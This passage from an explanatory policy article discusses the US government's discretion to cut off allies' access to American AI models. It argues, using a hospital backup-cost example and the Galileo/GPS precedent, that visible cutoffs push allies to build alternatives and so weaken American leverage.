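The argument for preserving the US government's discretion is that it may have to decide within hours how to respond to a model that can attack critical systems, and that an ally's networks may be easier to penetrate than America's. Trump told Axios that the United States is "leading everybody by a lot", which implies that allies have few alternatives. Their behavior partly supports this. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration during the shutdown, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing afterward.

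However, the administration said in its July 2025 AI plan that it wants allies to build on American technology. Chavez argues that each visible cutoff gives them another reason to replace that technology. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells an alternative, told Axios that governments will work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't". The US government accepted similar reasoning about China in 2025, when it relaxed some chip controls for fear of losing customers to Huawei.

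American leverage can weaken even if no customer leaves its American supplier. Suppose the hospital in Munich expects a long shutdown to cost it €1 million and puts the chance of one at 2 percent a year. A backup that prevented the whole loss would be worth €20,000 a year. If a cutoff elsewhere raises the hospital's estimate to 10 percent, the same backup is worth €100,000 a year, which may be enough to pay for a server and someone to maintain it. Once the hospital has the backup, it will have much less to fear from a later threat to cut off its service.

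Countries tend to keep such backups after the original fear has faded. Europe kept building Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, after the United States stopped degrading GPS, and Galileo has been in service since 2016. Most new phones can use both systems, so if the United States switched off civilian GPS over Europe today, most drivers could still navigate using Galileo.
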